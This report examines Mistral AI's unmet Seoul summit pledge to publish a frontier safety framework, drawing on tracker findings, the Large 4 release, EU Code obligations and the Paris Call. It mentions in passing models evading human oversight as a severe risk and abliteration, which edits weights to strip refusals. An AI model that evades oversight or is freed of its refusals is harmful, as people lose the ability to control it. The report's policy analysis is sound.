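# Mistral AI's missing frontier safety framework

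## What did Mistral AI promise at the Seoul summit?

Mistral AI is a French company that builds large language models. Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, three researchers who had worked at Google DeepMind and Meta, founded it in Paris in April 2023. The company is best known for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and nobody can recall after release. It also sells models whose weights it keeps private. Its first open model, released in September 2023, had about 7 billion parameters. In October 2026 it released the weights of Mistral Large 4, which has a trillion parameters. Mistral calls Large 4 the best open model built in the West (Nolan 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*).

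On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, Mistral and fifteen other companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments ("the Commitments"), a set of voluntary pledges about severe risks from the most capable AI. Each company pledged to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. METR, a research non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, keeps a running list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In December 2025, Mistral was still among the signatories listed there without a framework.

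### What a safety framework is

In a safety framework, a developer writes down in advance how it will assess its models for severe risks, which levels of risk it will not accept, and what it will do when a model nears them. Most of these frameworks rely on what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make and use a biological weapon, then the developer tightens security, restricts who can use the model and monitors its use. The "if" half is the threshold, the level at which a severe risk counts as intolerable unless adequately mitigated.

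METR proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company adopted such a policy that September. In the same month the British government, preparing for its AI summit at Bletchley Park, asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta did so in October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Mistral, then six months old, was not one of them.

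Officials set out their reasons in a companion paper, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). They said companies could learn from one another's practices, and openness might raise public trust and so speed up adoption. They also argued for setting thresholds in advance. If a company describes its threshold in testable terms, several observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has crossed it. The company then knows how to respond before it is under pressure to launch, and outsiders can check whether it responded as planned. Officials added that a developer's risk threshold concerns harm to other people, who have an interest in knowing where it is set.

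According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), three of the sixteen companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had detailed frameworks by the time of the Seoul summit. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, notes that the Commitments drew on those three documents. The other thirteen companies, including Mistral, had not yet written theirs.

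### The text, paragraph by paragraph

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) opens with an undertaking by the companies to develop and deploy their frontier models responsibly, following the voluntary commitments listed below it. They will also publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by "the upcoming AI Summit in France" to demonstrate how they have done this. The text gives no calendar date, but *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), a paper from the weeks before the Paris summit, gives the deadline as that meeting, on 10 and 11 February 2025.

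Eight numbered paragraphs follow. The first five concern how companies find and manage risks.

Under paragraph I, companies promise to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout each model's life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work. Where appropriate, they should also consider results from independent evaluators and from the government of the country where they are headquartered, which for Mistral is France.

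Under Paragraph II, the most demanding, companies set thresholds for intolerable risk, then check whether a model has crossed them and how close it has come. They should take advice from trusted actors, explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. They may define a threshold by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which the model is used. A footnote adds that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

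Under Paragraph III, companies describe how they will choose and apply mitigations, the measures that keep risk below the thresholds. These include changes to a model's behaviour and strong security for unreleased weights. For an open-weight developer, that security ends on the day of release, so the company has to take most of its measures against severe risks before then.

In paragraph IV, companies promise to have explicit processes for a model that meets or passes a threshold. They also promise to continue developing or deploying it only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. In the extreme case where no mitigation is enough, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Paragraph V commits them to keep investing in their ability to meet these commitments, and to both take account of and contribute to best practice and international standards.

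The last three paragraphs concern accountability and openness. Paragraph VI, on internal governance, commits companies to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to carry out paragraphs I to V. Under paragraph VII, they are publicly transparent about how they are implementing the first six. Under paragraph VIII, they explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments, academics and civil society take part in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it. The words "if at all" mean that a company could comply by saying it involves no outsiders.

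Under an exception in paragraph VII, a company may withhold information if publishing it would make the risk greater, or would give away commercial secrets whose loss outweighs the benefit to society. It should still share the withheld detail with trusted actors, including its home government, as appropriate. Mistral could therefore properly tell the French authorities things that it never tells the public. The opening undertaking to publish a framework has no such exception. The paragraph VII exception fits a commercially valuable technique or a test method that would help an attacker, but applying it to an entire framework would be a strained reading.

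The commitments apply only to frontier AI, which a footnote defines as general-purpose models or systems that are highly capable, can handle many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The definition includes no benchmark, computing threshold or list of models. It also doesn't specify whether "the most advanced models" are those of May 2024 or those available when a model is assessed. In practice, each company judges for itself whether it has a frontier model.

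### What was fixed and what was left open

Three requirements are firm: the framework must be public, it must address severe risks, and it was due by the Paris summit. Outsiders can check whether it is public and whether it met the deadline.

The Commitments leave most of the substance to each company. They set no threshold for any risk and don't list the risks a framework has to cover. Examples of severe risks appear instead in a statement that France, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the next day. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul* summarises the statement, which mentions models that help people acquire chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, said companies would set the levels of risk beyond which they would not release a model, and governments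 would work out where risks become severe.

The frameworks that did appear show how much discretion this left companies. Anthropic's threshold for weapons, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use them. xAI instead uses scores on public benchmarks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria and found their promises so vague that a reader often could not tell whether a company had kept them. A company that matched the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. A company could therefore keep its promise to publish a framework by publishing a weak one.

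Companies may also change how they approach the Commitments. Their approaches "may evolve in the future", provided that they publish updates explaining the changes. This clause covers the approaches in paragraphs I to VIII, not the deadline, which is in the opening undertaking. A company that read the clause as covering the deadline too would still have to explain any change publicly.

The Commitments are voluntary, and nobody can enforce them. The text provides for no supervisory body, penalty or complaints procedure. *AI Seoul Summit* reports that Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and a spokesperson answered that the agreements "speak for themselves". Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the international report on AI safety, welcomed the pledges but said that regulation would have to accompany them.

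### A framework on one page

The page below is a fictional example, with invented numbers, of how much a company would have had to write. It covers a single risk and tries to answer paragraphs I to IV as briefly as possible for a developer that releases open weights.

> The risk is that a model enables people with little training to attack a water or power utility. (I) To assess this risk, the company tests each frontier model halfway through training and again before release. Twenty computer science graduates with no experience of industrial systems get two weeks and the model's help to break into a replica of a water plant's control network. Twenty others get only a search engine. Since anyone can retrain a downloaded model, the testers use a copy that no longer refuses harmful requests. (II) The risk is intolerable if the group with the model achieves at least four more break-ins than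 the group without it. A small gang cutting off a town's water by following the model's instructions would be an intolerable situation. A gap of two or three is a warning, and the company repeats the test monthly. It chose four after consulting the national cybersecurity agency, because a smaller gap could easily be luck. (III) To reduce the risk, the company removes material on attacking industrial systems from the training data and keeps unreleased weights on machines that only named staff can reach. It can also withhold the weights and offer the model through its own servers, where it can block requests for help with such attacks. (IV) If a model reaches the threshold, the company stops training and cancels the release. It then adds mitigations and repeats the test on the version that it means to offer. It proceeds only if the gap is below four, and abandons the model if it cannot achieve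 that.

The page would take about half a day to draft, though the trial behind it would take much more work. It reveals no trade secrets, and an outside laboratory could repeat the test and dispute the result. An expert might think four is far too many. The page also does not address paragraphs V to VIII, and since the undertaking refers to severe risks in the plural, a real framework would need a similar page for each of several dangers, plus one on who is responsible and which outsiders have a say.

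### Who signed, and when

The sixteen original signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM, Inflection AI, Cohere, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. The UK government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, includes statements from people at or advising every signatory except Mistral, Naver and Samsung.

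Four more companies, Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. The UK government added them to its list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025). The government's page showed no further changes as of June 2026, so Mistral was still on the list then.

The number of signatories without a framework depends on whether the count includes companies that joined late. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight out of twenty. Two of those eight, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined on 7 February, three days before the deadline, so they had only a weekend to publish a framework, while Mistral had almost nine months. METR's list of December 2025 gives six of the original sixteen companies, or four if the related documents that IBM and Samsung published are accepted. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that reported on the promises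 nine days after the summit opened, also counted only the original sixteen.

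## Did Mistral miss the deadline, and how do the trackers know?

Mistral missed the deadline. It had no public safety framework when the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025, and outside reviewers still found none in June 2026. The clearest evidence comes from METR, which records which companies have published frameworks. Three other trackers grade companies, but their grades also reflect the quality of a company's documents, how it tests its models and, in one case, what its leaders say in public. A bad grade is therefore weaker evidence of a missing framework than METR's record.

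### Who published and who did not

In March 2025, a few weeks after the deadline, METR counted twelve companies with a framework, and Mistral was not among them. Mistral presumably had none at the February deadline either, since there is no sign that it published one and then withdrew it. METR counted again in December 2025 and found the same twelve.

Ten of the twelve, all but Magic and Nvidia, were original signatories. The original sixteen divide as follows.

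| What METR found | Original signatories |
|---|---|
| Framework already public before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), OpenAI |
| Framework public by March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver |
| Draft framework public by March 2025 | xAI |
| Narrower document only | IBM, Samsung Electronics |
| No framework as of December 2025 | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

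IBM and Samsung are judgement calls. In March 2025, METR said in a footnote that both had published "similar documents" in response to the Commitments. In its December list, METR noted that IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and that Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on Samsung's own devices.

Mistral would not have needed an ambitious document to join METR's list, and METR warns that a listing is not an endorsement. Paragraph II of the Commitments requires thresholds, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve frameworks. Those from Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had none. Cohere's framework deals mainly with risks to its business customers, such as insecure code and discriminatory outputs.

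The three companies with frameworks before Seoul were on time, but it is unclear whether all of the other seven were. Meta published in the days before the summit. Amazon's file name includes the dates 7 and 9 February. Cohere's includes "february-2025", which is consistent with the deadline but doesn't prove that Cohere met it. For G42, Microsoft and Naver, METR's March count shows only that their frameworks were out within weeks of the summit.

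xAI had only a draft, and the version that METR linked in March carries the date 20 February, ten days after the summit opened. By December METR had dropped the word "draft" from xAI's entry. The finished text dates from 20 August 2025, six months late. xAI shows that a company could miss the deadline and still publish something afterwards.

### What happened in Paris

The deadline fell at a summit whose focus had largely shifted away from severe risks. Britain had called the first meeting in the series, at Bletchley Park, the AI Safety Summit. France called its own the AI Action Summit and devoted much of the programme to investment, jobs and AI in the public interest. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

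About sixty countries signed a closing statement, but the United States and Britain declined. The signatories noted the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits but didn't say which companies had kept them or ask for the missing frameworks.

France was also in an awkward position because it was hosting the summit and one of its own companies had not delivered a safety framework. In a television interview shortly before the summit, President Emmanuel Macron urged viewers to download Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, instead of ChatGPT.

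When The Midas Project announced its findings, it did not mention any government that had asked a company for a missing framework. Jimmy Pham, its programme manager, urged governments and civil society to stop companies "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" they had not kept. Officials may have raised the matter privately with Mistral or other companies, but in public they left that to non-profits.

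### What the graders found

The Midas Project graded the original signatories on their policies and reported that ten of the sixteen had not fully kept the promise. Of the ten, it named only Meta, xAI and Mistral. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. The announcement doesn't give Mistral's grade or the reason for it. An F seems likely, because METR also counts six original signatories without a full framework, but the two groups of six may not be the same companies.

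METR counted ten original signatories that had published a framework, and the Midas Project counted ten that had fallen short. Since there were only sixteen companies, at least four must be in both groups. Meta is one of them, because its framework was public but the Midas Project found it incomplete. So being named alongside Meta doesn't show that Mistral had published no framework, but METR's list does.

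Four months before the deadline, SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, assessed six companies on how they searched their models for flaws, modelled threats and reduced risk. *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (Chow, 2024), published in Time magazine, reported that SaferAI labelled Mistral and Meta "very weak". xAI scored lowest, with zero out of five, and Anthropic scored highest, with 2.2.

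The SaferAI rating predates the deadline, so it cannot show that Mistral missed it. Meta had the same label in October and had published a framework by February. The rating also depends heavily on what companies disclose. SaferAI's researchers assessed testing procedures but did not test any models themselves. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said xAI scored zero because it had published almost nothing about risk management. A company that managed risk carefully but published nothing about it would also have scored badly.

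The later study of the twelve published frameworks, by Stelling and colleagues, also came from SaferAI. Its scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Mistral received no score, rather than a zero, because it had no framework to assess. This method is a little unfair to the companies that published, because Cohere ranks last while Mistral, which published less, is not ranked.

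The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, includes companies whether or not they have a framework. In the July 2026 edition, Mistral came last of nine companies, with an F overall and a score of 0.33 on a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3. The Institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts used it to grade the companies in six areas. Mistral received an F in five of them and a D- for information sharing.

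Under the heading of the Seoul commitments, the Future of Life Institute recorded that Mistral had signed and that "the safety framework is not published". For the missed promise, this entry matters more than the grades. The institute recorded the same for Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and recommended that Mistral publish a full safety framework and governance structure. The Index does not cover Inflection AI or the Technology Innovation Institute, so it gives no newer evidence on them than METR's December 2025 list.

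The experts worked from grading sheets, in which one row covers how much risk each company will tolerate. OpenAI's entry defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's refers to more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from an attack. Mistral's entry contains no figure. Staff at the Future of Life Institute filled it with the passage from the Commitments about companies setting thresholds, and noted that Mistral had signed but had not published a framework. In other rows, including those on audits and board oversight, they wrote "Not applicable" for Mistral.

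The experts still used some discretion in grading frameworks. Neither Mistral nor Z.ai had published a framework, but Mistral received an F and Z.ai a D-. The Future of Life Institute says the experts gave Z.ai slightly more credit because it has a dedicated safety team.

Mistral's overall F came mostly from problems other than the missing framework, including poor results on safety benchmarks. The overall score is the average of the scores in six areas. Google DeepMind's framework earned a C, or 2.0 points. If Mistral had published one as good, its score in that area would have risen by at most 2.0, and its overall score by at most a sixth of that, to about 0.66. xAI, which has a published framework, failed with 0.65. A framework might also have helped Mistral in other areas.

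### How far the evidence goes

The failure to find Mistral's framework is unusually strong evidence that it doesn't exist, because the company promised to publish it. If specialists who collect these documents cannot find it, Mistral has not made it public in any useful sense, even if there is a copy somewhere on the internet.

METR also seems to search carefully. It found Samsung's document among the company's sustainability policies, which is not an obvious place to look. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR had updated its entries for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, so its listing of Mistral as a company without a framework was probably up to date too.

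Mistral also had an easy opportunity to tell the researchers if they had missed something. On 20 April 2026 the Future of Life Institute emailed all nine companies in its Index a survey about their safety practices, frameworks and teams. Five replied, including Z.ai, which had no framework to point to. Mistral, xAI, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not reply. Mistral's silence is only weak evidence that it had no framework, because xAI had one and didn't reply either.

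A tracker can also find a document and decide that it doesn't count as a framework, as METR did with IBM's. A mistake in that judgment would be harder to rule out than a failed search, because it depends on what one thinks a framework must contain. The same judgment could affect whether trackers count anything Mistral has released or signed since the summit.

The trackers have shown that Mistral did not publish safety rules, but a search of public documents cannot show whether it has any internally. Mistral's staff may test for dangerous capabilities before each release. They may also have thresholds that they keep to themselves or share with French officials, as the Commitments allow. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that public evidence makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Stelling and colleagues caution that even a published framework may not reflect what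 the company actually does.

All four organisations want companies to write frameworks, and some have a stake in how they are written. METR came up with the idea, offers to help developers, and publishes sample drafts, including one for companies whose models are not yet at the frontier. The Midas Project is a campaigning watchdog, and its grades are its own opinion of each policy. SaferAI marks frameworks against a risk-management scheme that its own founder helped to design. Most of SaferAI's money in 2024 came from Founders Pledge, a non-profit, and Jaan Tallinn, an investor, according to Chow. One of the Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators is support for a ban on superintelligence, which not every careful developer would accept as a measure of safety.

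These views could easily affect a grade, but they are much less likely to affect a judgment about whether a document exists. Mistral could have settled that question with a single link.

The trackers also borrow from one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four separate searches would be. Stelling and colleagues refer readers to METR for a list of frameworks. The Future of Life Institute took its framework indicators from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence in compiling its own, although the Institute's experts did the scoring. If one organisation had overlooked a Mistral document, the others might have repeated the mistake. But the mistake would have had to last from early 2025 to the middle of 2026 without Mistral correcting it in the Institute's survey.

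The Index, the most recent of these sources, came out in July but covers evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so it could not include any framework Mistral published after that date.

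## Has Mistral published anything since that would count?

Mistral does not appear to have published a safety framework as of early December 2026. The last systematic check, by the Future of Life Institute, covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, and the evidence since then is thinner. When Mistral released its largest model in October, it wrote about refusals and outside testing but gave no thresholds. A document posted on one of its legal or documentation pages after June could have gone unnoticed, though that seems unlikely.

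Mistral's website lists key dates in the company's history from June 2023, when its first employee joined, to April 2026. The list includes an environmental study and a "European AI playbook", but not the Seoul pledge or a safety framework. The entry for the week before the Paris summit is for a new version of Le Chat.

### Safety publications that are not frameworks

Mistral's *Child abuse prevention* commits the company to principles against child sexual abuse in how it develops, deploys and maintains its models. The harm is grave, but it is not one of the severe risks that governments described at Seoul.

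In August 2026, Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks content for other AI products. According to *Introducing Shieldstral*, a developer writes a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes physical violence, and supplies the text or image. The model compares how likely "yes" and "no" are as answers and turns the result into a score. The developer chooses the score at which content is blocked.

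That cut-off applies to a single message, so it isn't a threshold in the Seoul sense, which determines when the company should stop developing or releasing a model. Mistral could cite Shieldstral in a framework as one of its mitigations, at least for models on its own servers. People who download a model's weights can run it without the classifier.

### The release of Mistral Large 4

On 6 October 2026, Mistral opened a public preview of Mistral Large 4 and said it would release the weights by the end of the month. Until then, security companies, vetted partners and state authorities would red-team a version with less moderation and stronger cyber abilities, probing it for weaknesses and dangerous uses. This was sensible for an open-weight model because users can remove its refusals, so testing only the moderated version would have missed much of what an attacker could do.

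The timetable is less reassuring, because Mistral announced the release date before the testers had finished. A bad result could still have delayed the release, but Mistral didn't say what result would be bad enough. Mistral also kept training the model with three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks. According to Nolan, this raised its score on one coding benchmark from 28 to 41 percent. Tests on the early October version would therefore have understated what the final version could do.

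Mistral released the weights on 29 October. In the announcement, Mistral reported that the model refused 96.6 percent of malicious cyber requests on average, up from about 95 percent for the preview. The requests came from three test prompt sets, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm. In Mistral's own comparison, the Chinese open model Kimi K3 refused 94 percent, GLM-5.3 refused 87 percent and DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused 51 percent.

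At that rate, about one malicious request in thirty gets through, and an attacker can rephrase a request and try again. The figure's main weakness is that it covers only the model as Mistral shipped it. It measures how often the model declines to help, but not how much the model could help someone who had removed the refusals.

The answer may be quite a lot. According to Mistral, the preview solved 93 percent of the exercises in Cybench, a set of 40 security-competition challenges. It scored 82 percent on a test of reproducing a real software vulnerability and then patching it, the highest of any model. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero on that test because they refused the task. Mistral argues that defenders need a model that won't refuse, since fixing a flaw often starts with proving it is real. That's a good argument for the model's usefulness, but attackers need to reproduce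 vulnerabilities too. A framework would specify how much of this ability is too much to release.

The outside results Mistral has quoted don't settle this either. For example, the consultancy Booz Allen found that the model matched other frontier cyber models at detecting vulnerabilities in source code, which shows how well it serves defenders.

The table compares the two announcements of Large 4 with the Commitments.

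| Paragraph of the Commitments | What Mistral disclosed about Large 4 |
|---|---|
| I. Risk assessment | Partial: refusal tests for cyber requests, and red-teaming before the weights came out |
| II. Thresholds | None stated |
| III. Mitigations | Partial: built-in refusals, which users can remove |
| IV. Process if a model reaches a threshold | None stated |
| V. Investment in safety and best practice | Partial: work with security companies on testing |
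| VI. Roles and resources | None stated |
| VII. Public transparency | Partial: some test results, but no account of how Mistral carries out paragraphs I to VI |
| VIII. Involvement of outsiders | Partial: Mistral says which kinds of outsiders tested the model, but not what say they had in the release |

A model card, the technical summary that developers usually publish with a model, could add test results to the first row. The card would come close to a framework only if Mistral also wrote down which results would stop a release. Even then, it would cover one model, whereas the Commitments call for a policy for all of a company's frontier models.

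### What Mistral may have sent to Brussels

Mistral could have an unpublished framework. It signed the EU Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that gives developers of general-purpose models a recognised way to show they comply with the EU AI Act. In the safety chapter, signatories commit to adopting a "Safety and Security Framework", much the same kind of document as the one promised at Seoul.

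The commitment is conditional, because signatories acknowledge in the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) that the chapter is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk, the AI Act's class of most capable general-purpose models. The examples in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* are OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. Releasing the weights doesn't exempt a company from these duties, since the Act spares open-source developers some paperwork only if their model doesn't have systemic risk.

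In its Framework, a company describes how it assesses and reduces systemic risks throughout a model's life. It defines measurable tiers of risk, explains how it uses them to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and describes the safeguards each tier would need. It also estimates when its models will reach tiers they have not yet reached. The Framework also covers when the company runs extra tests, who is responsible for what, how the company updates the document, and whether governments or other outsiders influence its decision to go ahead with a model.

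Much of this overlaps with the Commitments, and in places the Code is stricter. The Seoul text doesn't list specific risks, while signatories of the Code must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Mistral could also have started from METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample document based on the Code, with sections on model reports, responsibilities, serious incidents and record keeping.

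A real Framework goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The company sends an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the document. It also submits a report on each model with systemic risk, normally by the time the model goes on the market.

The public may see far less, because signatories publish only a summary of the Framework, and only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The Code sets no calendar date for publication. Signatories can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A company doesn't even have to publish the summary if all its models qualify as at least as safe as a suitable reference model that has already gone through the full process.

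Mistral could therefore have submitted a Framework to the Commission that outsiders cannot find. If so, it has done much of the planning it promised at Seoul, but submitting the Framework to a regulator does not fulfil its promise to publish the result.

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, have models evaluated and impose corrective measures, as the French AI safety organisation CeSIA explained in *Attachez vos ceintures* in July 2026. As a last resort it can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. The Act also allows the Commission to order a company to withdraw a model from the market, but this would do little about copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

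These powers apply only to duties under the Act, so the Commission cannot fine Mistral for breaking the commitment it made at Seoul. If Mistral has a model with systemic risk, however, the Commission could ask for a Framework, and would know whether one exists. It is unclear whether the Commission will use these powers firmly. On 9 July, CeSIA and six other European organisations sent the Commission's president an open letter urging Europe to apply its rules. Yoshua Bengio and Brando Benifei, a co-rapporteur for the Act in the European Parliament, also signed.

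### Is Large 4 a model with systemic risk?

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Outsiders can estimate the total for Large 4 from its size and the amount of training data. Large 4 has a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but uses only 49 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

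That gives 6 × 49 billion, or about 294 billion operations per token. Dividing 10^25 by this gives 34 trillion tokens, so Large 4 passed the threshold if Mistral trained it on more than that.

Mistral has apparently not disclosed how many tokens it used to train Large 4, but other developers' figures give a range. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2024, and the same amount would put Large 4 at about 4.4 × 10^24 operations, less than half the threshold. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion in 2025, which would put Large 4 just over the threshold.

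The hardware allows another rough check. Mistral says it trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. If each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second, a plausible but fairly good rate for this hardware, together they would reach 10^25 operations in about 30 days. At half that speed they would need two months. Mistral clearly had enough computing power to pass the threshold, even though its vice-president of science, Pierre Stock, told Nolan that the 10-megawatt cluster was "a fraction of what all the competitors use". However, the length of the training run is unknown.

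Both estimates are uncertain, but the token estimate is probably too low. Under the Act, all computation meant to improve a model before release counts, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. The extra three weeks of reinforcement learning in October would therefore count, and Large 4 could cross the threshold with fewer than 34 trillion tokens of ordinary training.

Mistral's earlier models are no easier to classify. In December 2025, the *Mistral Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a university centre that grades AI developers on openness, found no disclosure of the amount of data, training compute or hardware used for Mistral Medium 3. Mistral's help pages stated, "We do not communicate on our training datasets." The company has been a little more open about Large 4, disclosing the number and type of chips.

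A developer whose model reaches 10^25 operations must notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can classify a smaller model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities. The number of operations alone therefore doesn't determine Large 4's legal status. If neither Large 4 nor any other Mistral model is classified as posing systemic risk, the company may be complying with the Code without having a Framework. Its signature on the Code is therefore weak evidence that a private framework exists.

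### The Paris Call

Eleven days after releasing the weights of Large 4, Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, another set of safety promises. The call came out of a meeting that President Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, adds a tenth company, Sakana AI. Google and Meta did not sign.

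The version that the Élysée published, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), names the Seoul commitments among earlier efforts that "laid the groundwork" for cooperation. By signing, Mistral endorsed praise for a promise it had not kept. The passage includes no request for companies to fulfil those commitments.

The new promises partly overlap with the Commitments. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. Where appropriate, they will support testing by qualified independent evaluators. They will also work on a clear governance structure with defined responsibilities, enough resources and independent oversight. This last promise is close to paragraph VI of the Commitments.

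Two other passages matter particularly for an open-weight company. Developers promise to be able to halt any model they control, including models still in training or used only by their own staff. For Mistral, this covers models on its own servers but not copies of Large 4 on other people's machines. Developers also acknowledge the risk of abliteration, a way of editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. The 96.6 percent refusal rate cannot account for this risk. The text says it is important to address the risk while keeping the benefits of open weights, but contains no specific measure for doing so.

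Signatories of the Paris Call agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, and to create a public repository that could include red-teaming methods and stress test results. If Mistral did this for Large 4, outsiders could learn what the security companies and state authorities found in October, but not which findings would have stopped the release. The signatories also plan a common framework for evaluating and managing risk, but the text gives no deadline and does not require any company to publish its own framework or set thresholds. Mistral could therefore meet all its Paris Call commitments without publishing the framework it promised at Seoul.

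Stanciuc reports CeSIA's objection that the declaration has no enforcement power, and also points out that it contains no shared risk limits. CeSIA had already made a broader case against voluntary pledges in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, arguing that voluntary principles would end up abandoned, circumvented or ignored. It called for an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to help set common red lines and check that companies respected them.

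Mistral's conduct since Seoul supports that prediction, although ten of the sixteen original signatories published a framework without any legal threat. The Seoul text set a deadline and named a document to publish, so outsiders could tell who hadn't published it. It will be harder to tell whether a company has broken the Paris Call, because the company can always say that its evaluation findings are sensitive or that it is still working on its governance.

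## How has Mistral responded, and do the possible defences hold?

As of early December 2026, Mistral does not appear to have commented publicly on the missing framework, in English or French. A passing remark around the Paris summit may have gone unnoticed, but the company has since had better opportunities to explain itself. It did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey in April 2026. On 12 May, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, testified under oath for an hour and a half before a National Assembly inquiry into France's digital dependence, and the subject did not come up.

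The Assemblée nationale's transcript, *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), shows that two deputies gave Mensch a chance to discuss safety. Philippe Latombe, who chairs the inquiry, asked what ethical limits Mistral had set itself, and Arnaud Saint-Martin asked about its ethical safeguards. Mensch answered that Mistral's systems leave important decisions to people, that it has a team dedicated to security and safety, and that it gives customers tools to check what their applications do. He gave the sizes of his design team (about ten) and compliance team (five), but not of the safety team, and he didn't say whether that team could stop a release.

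### What Mensch says about AI risk

Mensch was sceptical of extreme risks before Mistral signed the Commitments. In April 2024 he called the industry's fascination with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most intellectual work, "very religious". *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI* (Hogg, 2024) reports that he told the New York Times he was a strong atheist and so didn't believe in AGI.

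He was blunter at the New Delhi AI summit on 20 February 2026, when Le Monde and the radio station France Inter asked him about the warnings from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. According to *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*, he called the warnings "mostly distraction tactics" and said the extreme risks were "still science fiction". He argued that the real danger in the near future was AI's influence on how people think and vote, and that the companies warning about catastrophe owned the tools that could exert that influence.

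At the May hearing he accused an American competitor of fear marketing over models that find and exploit software flaws. He said those abilities had been rising predictably at every developer for six months. In June, franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026) reported his view that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted regulation to stop competitors from catching up.

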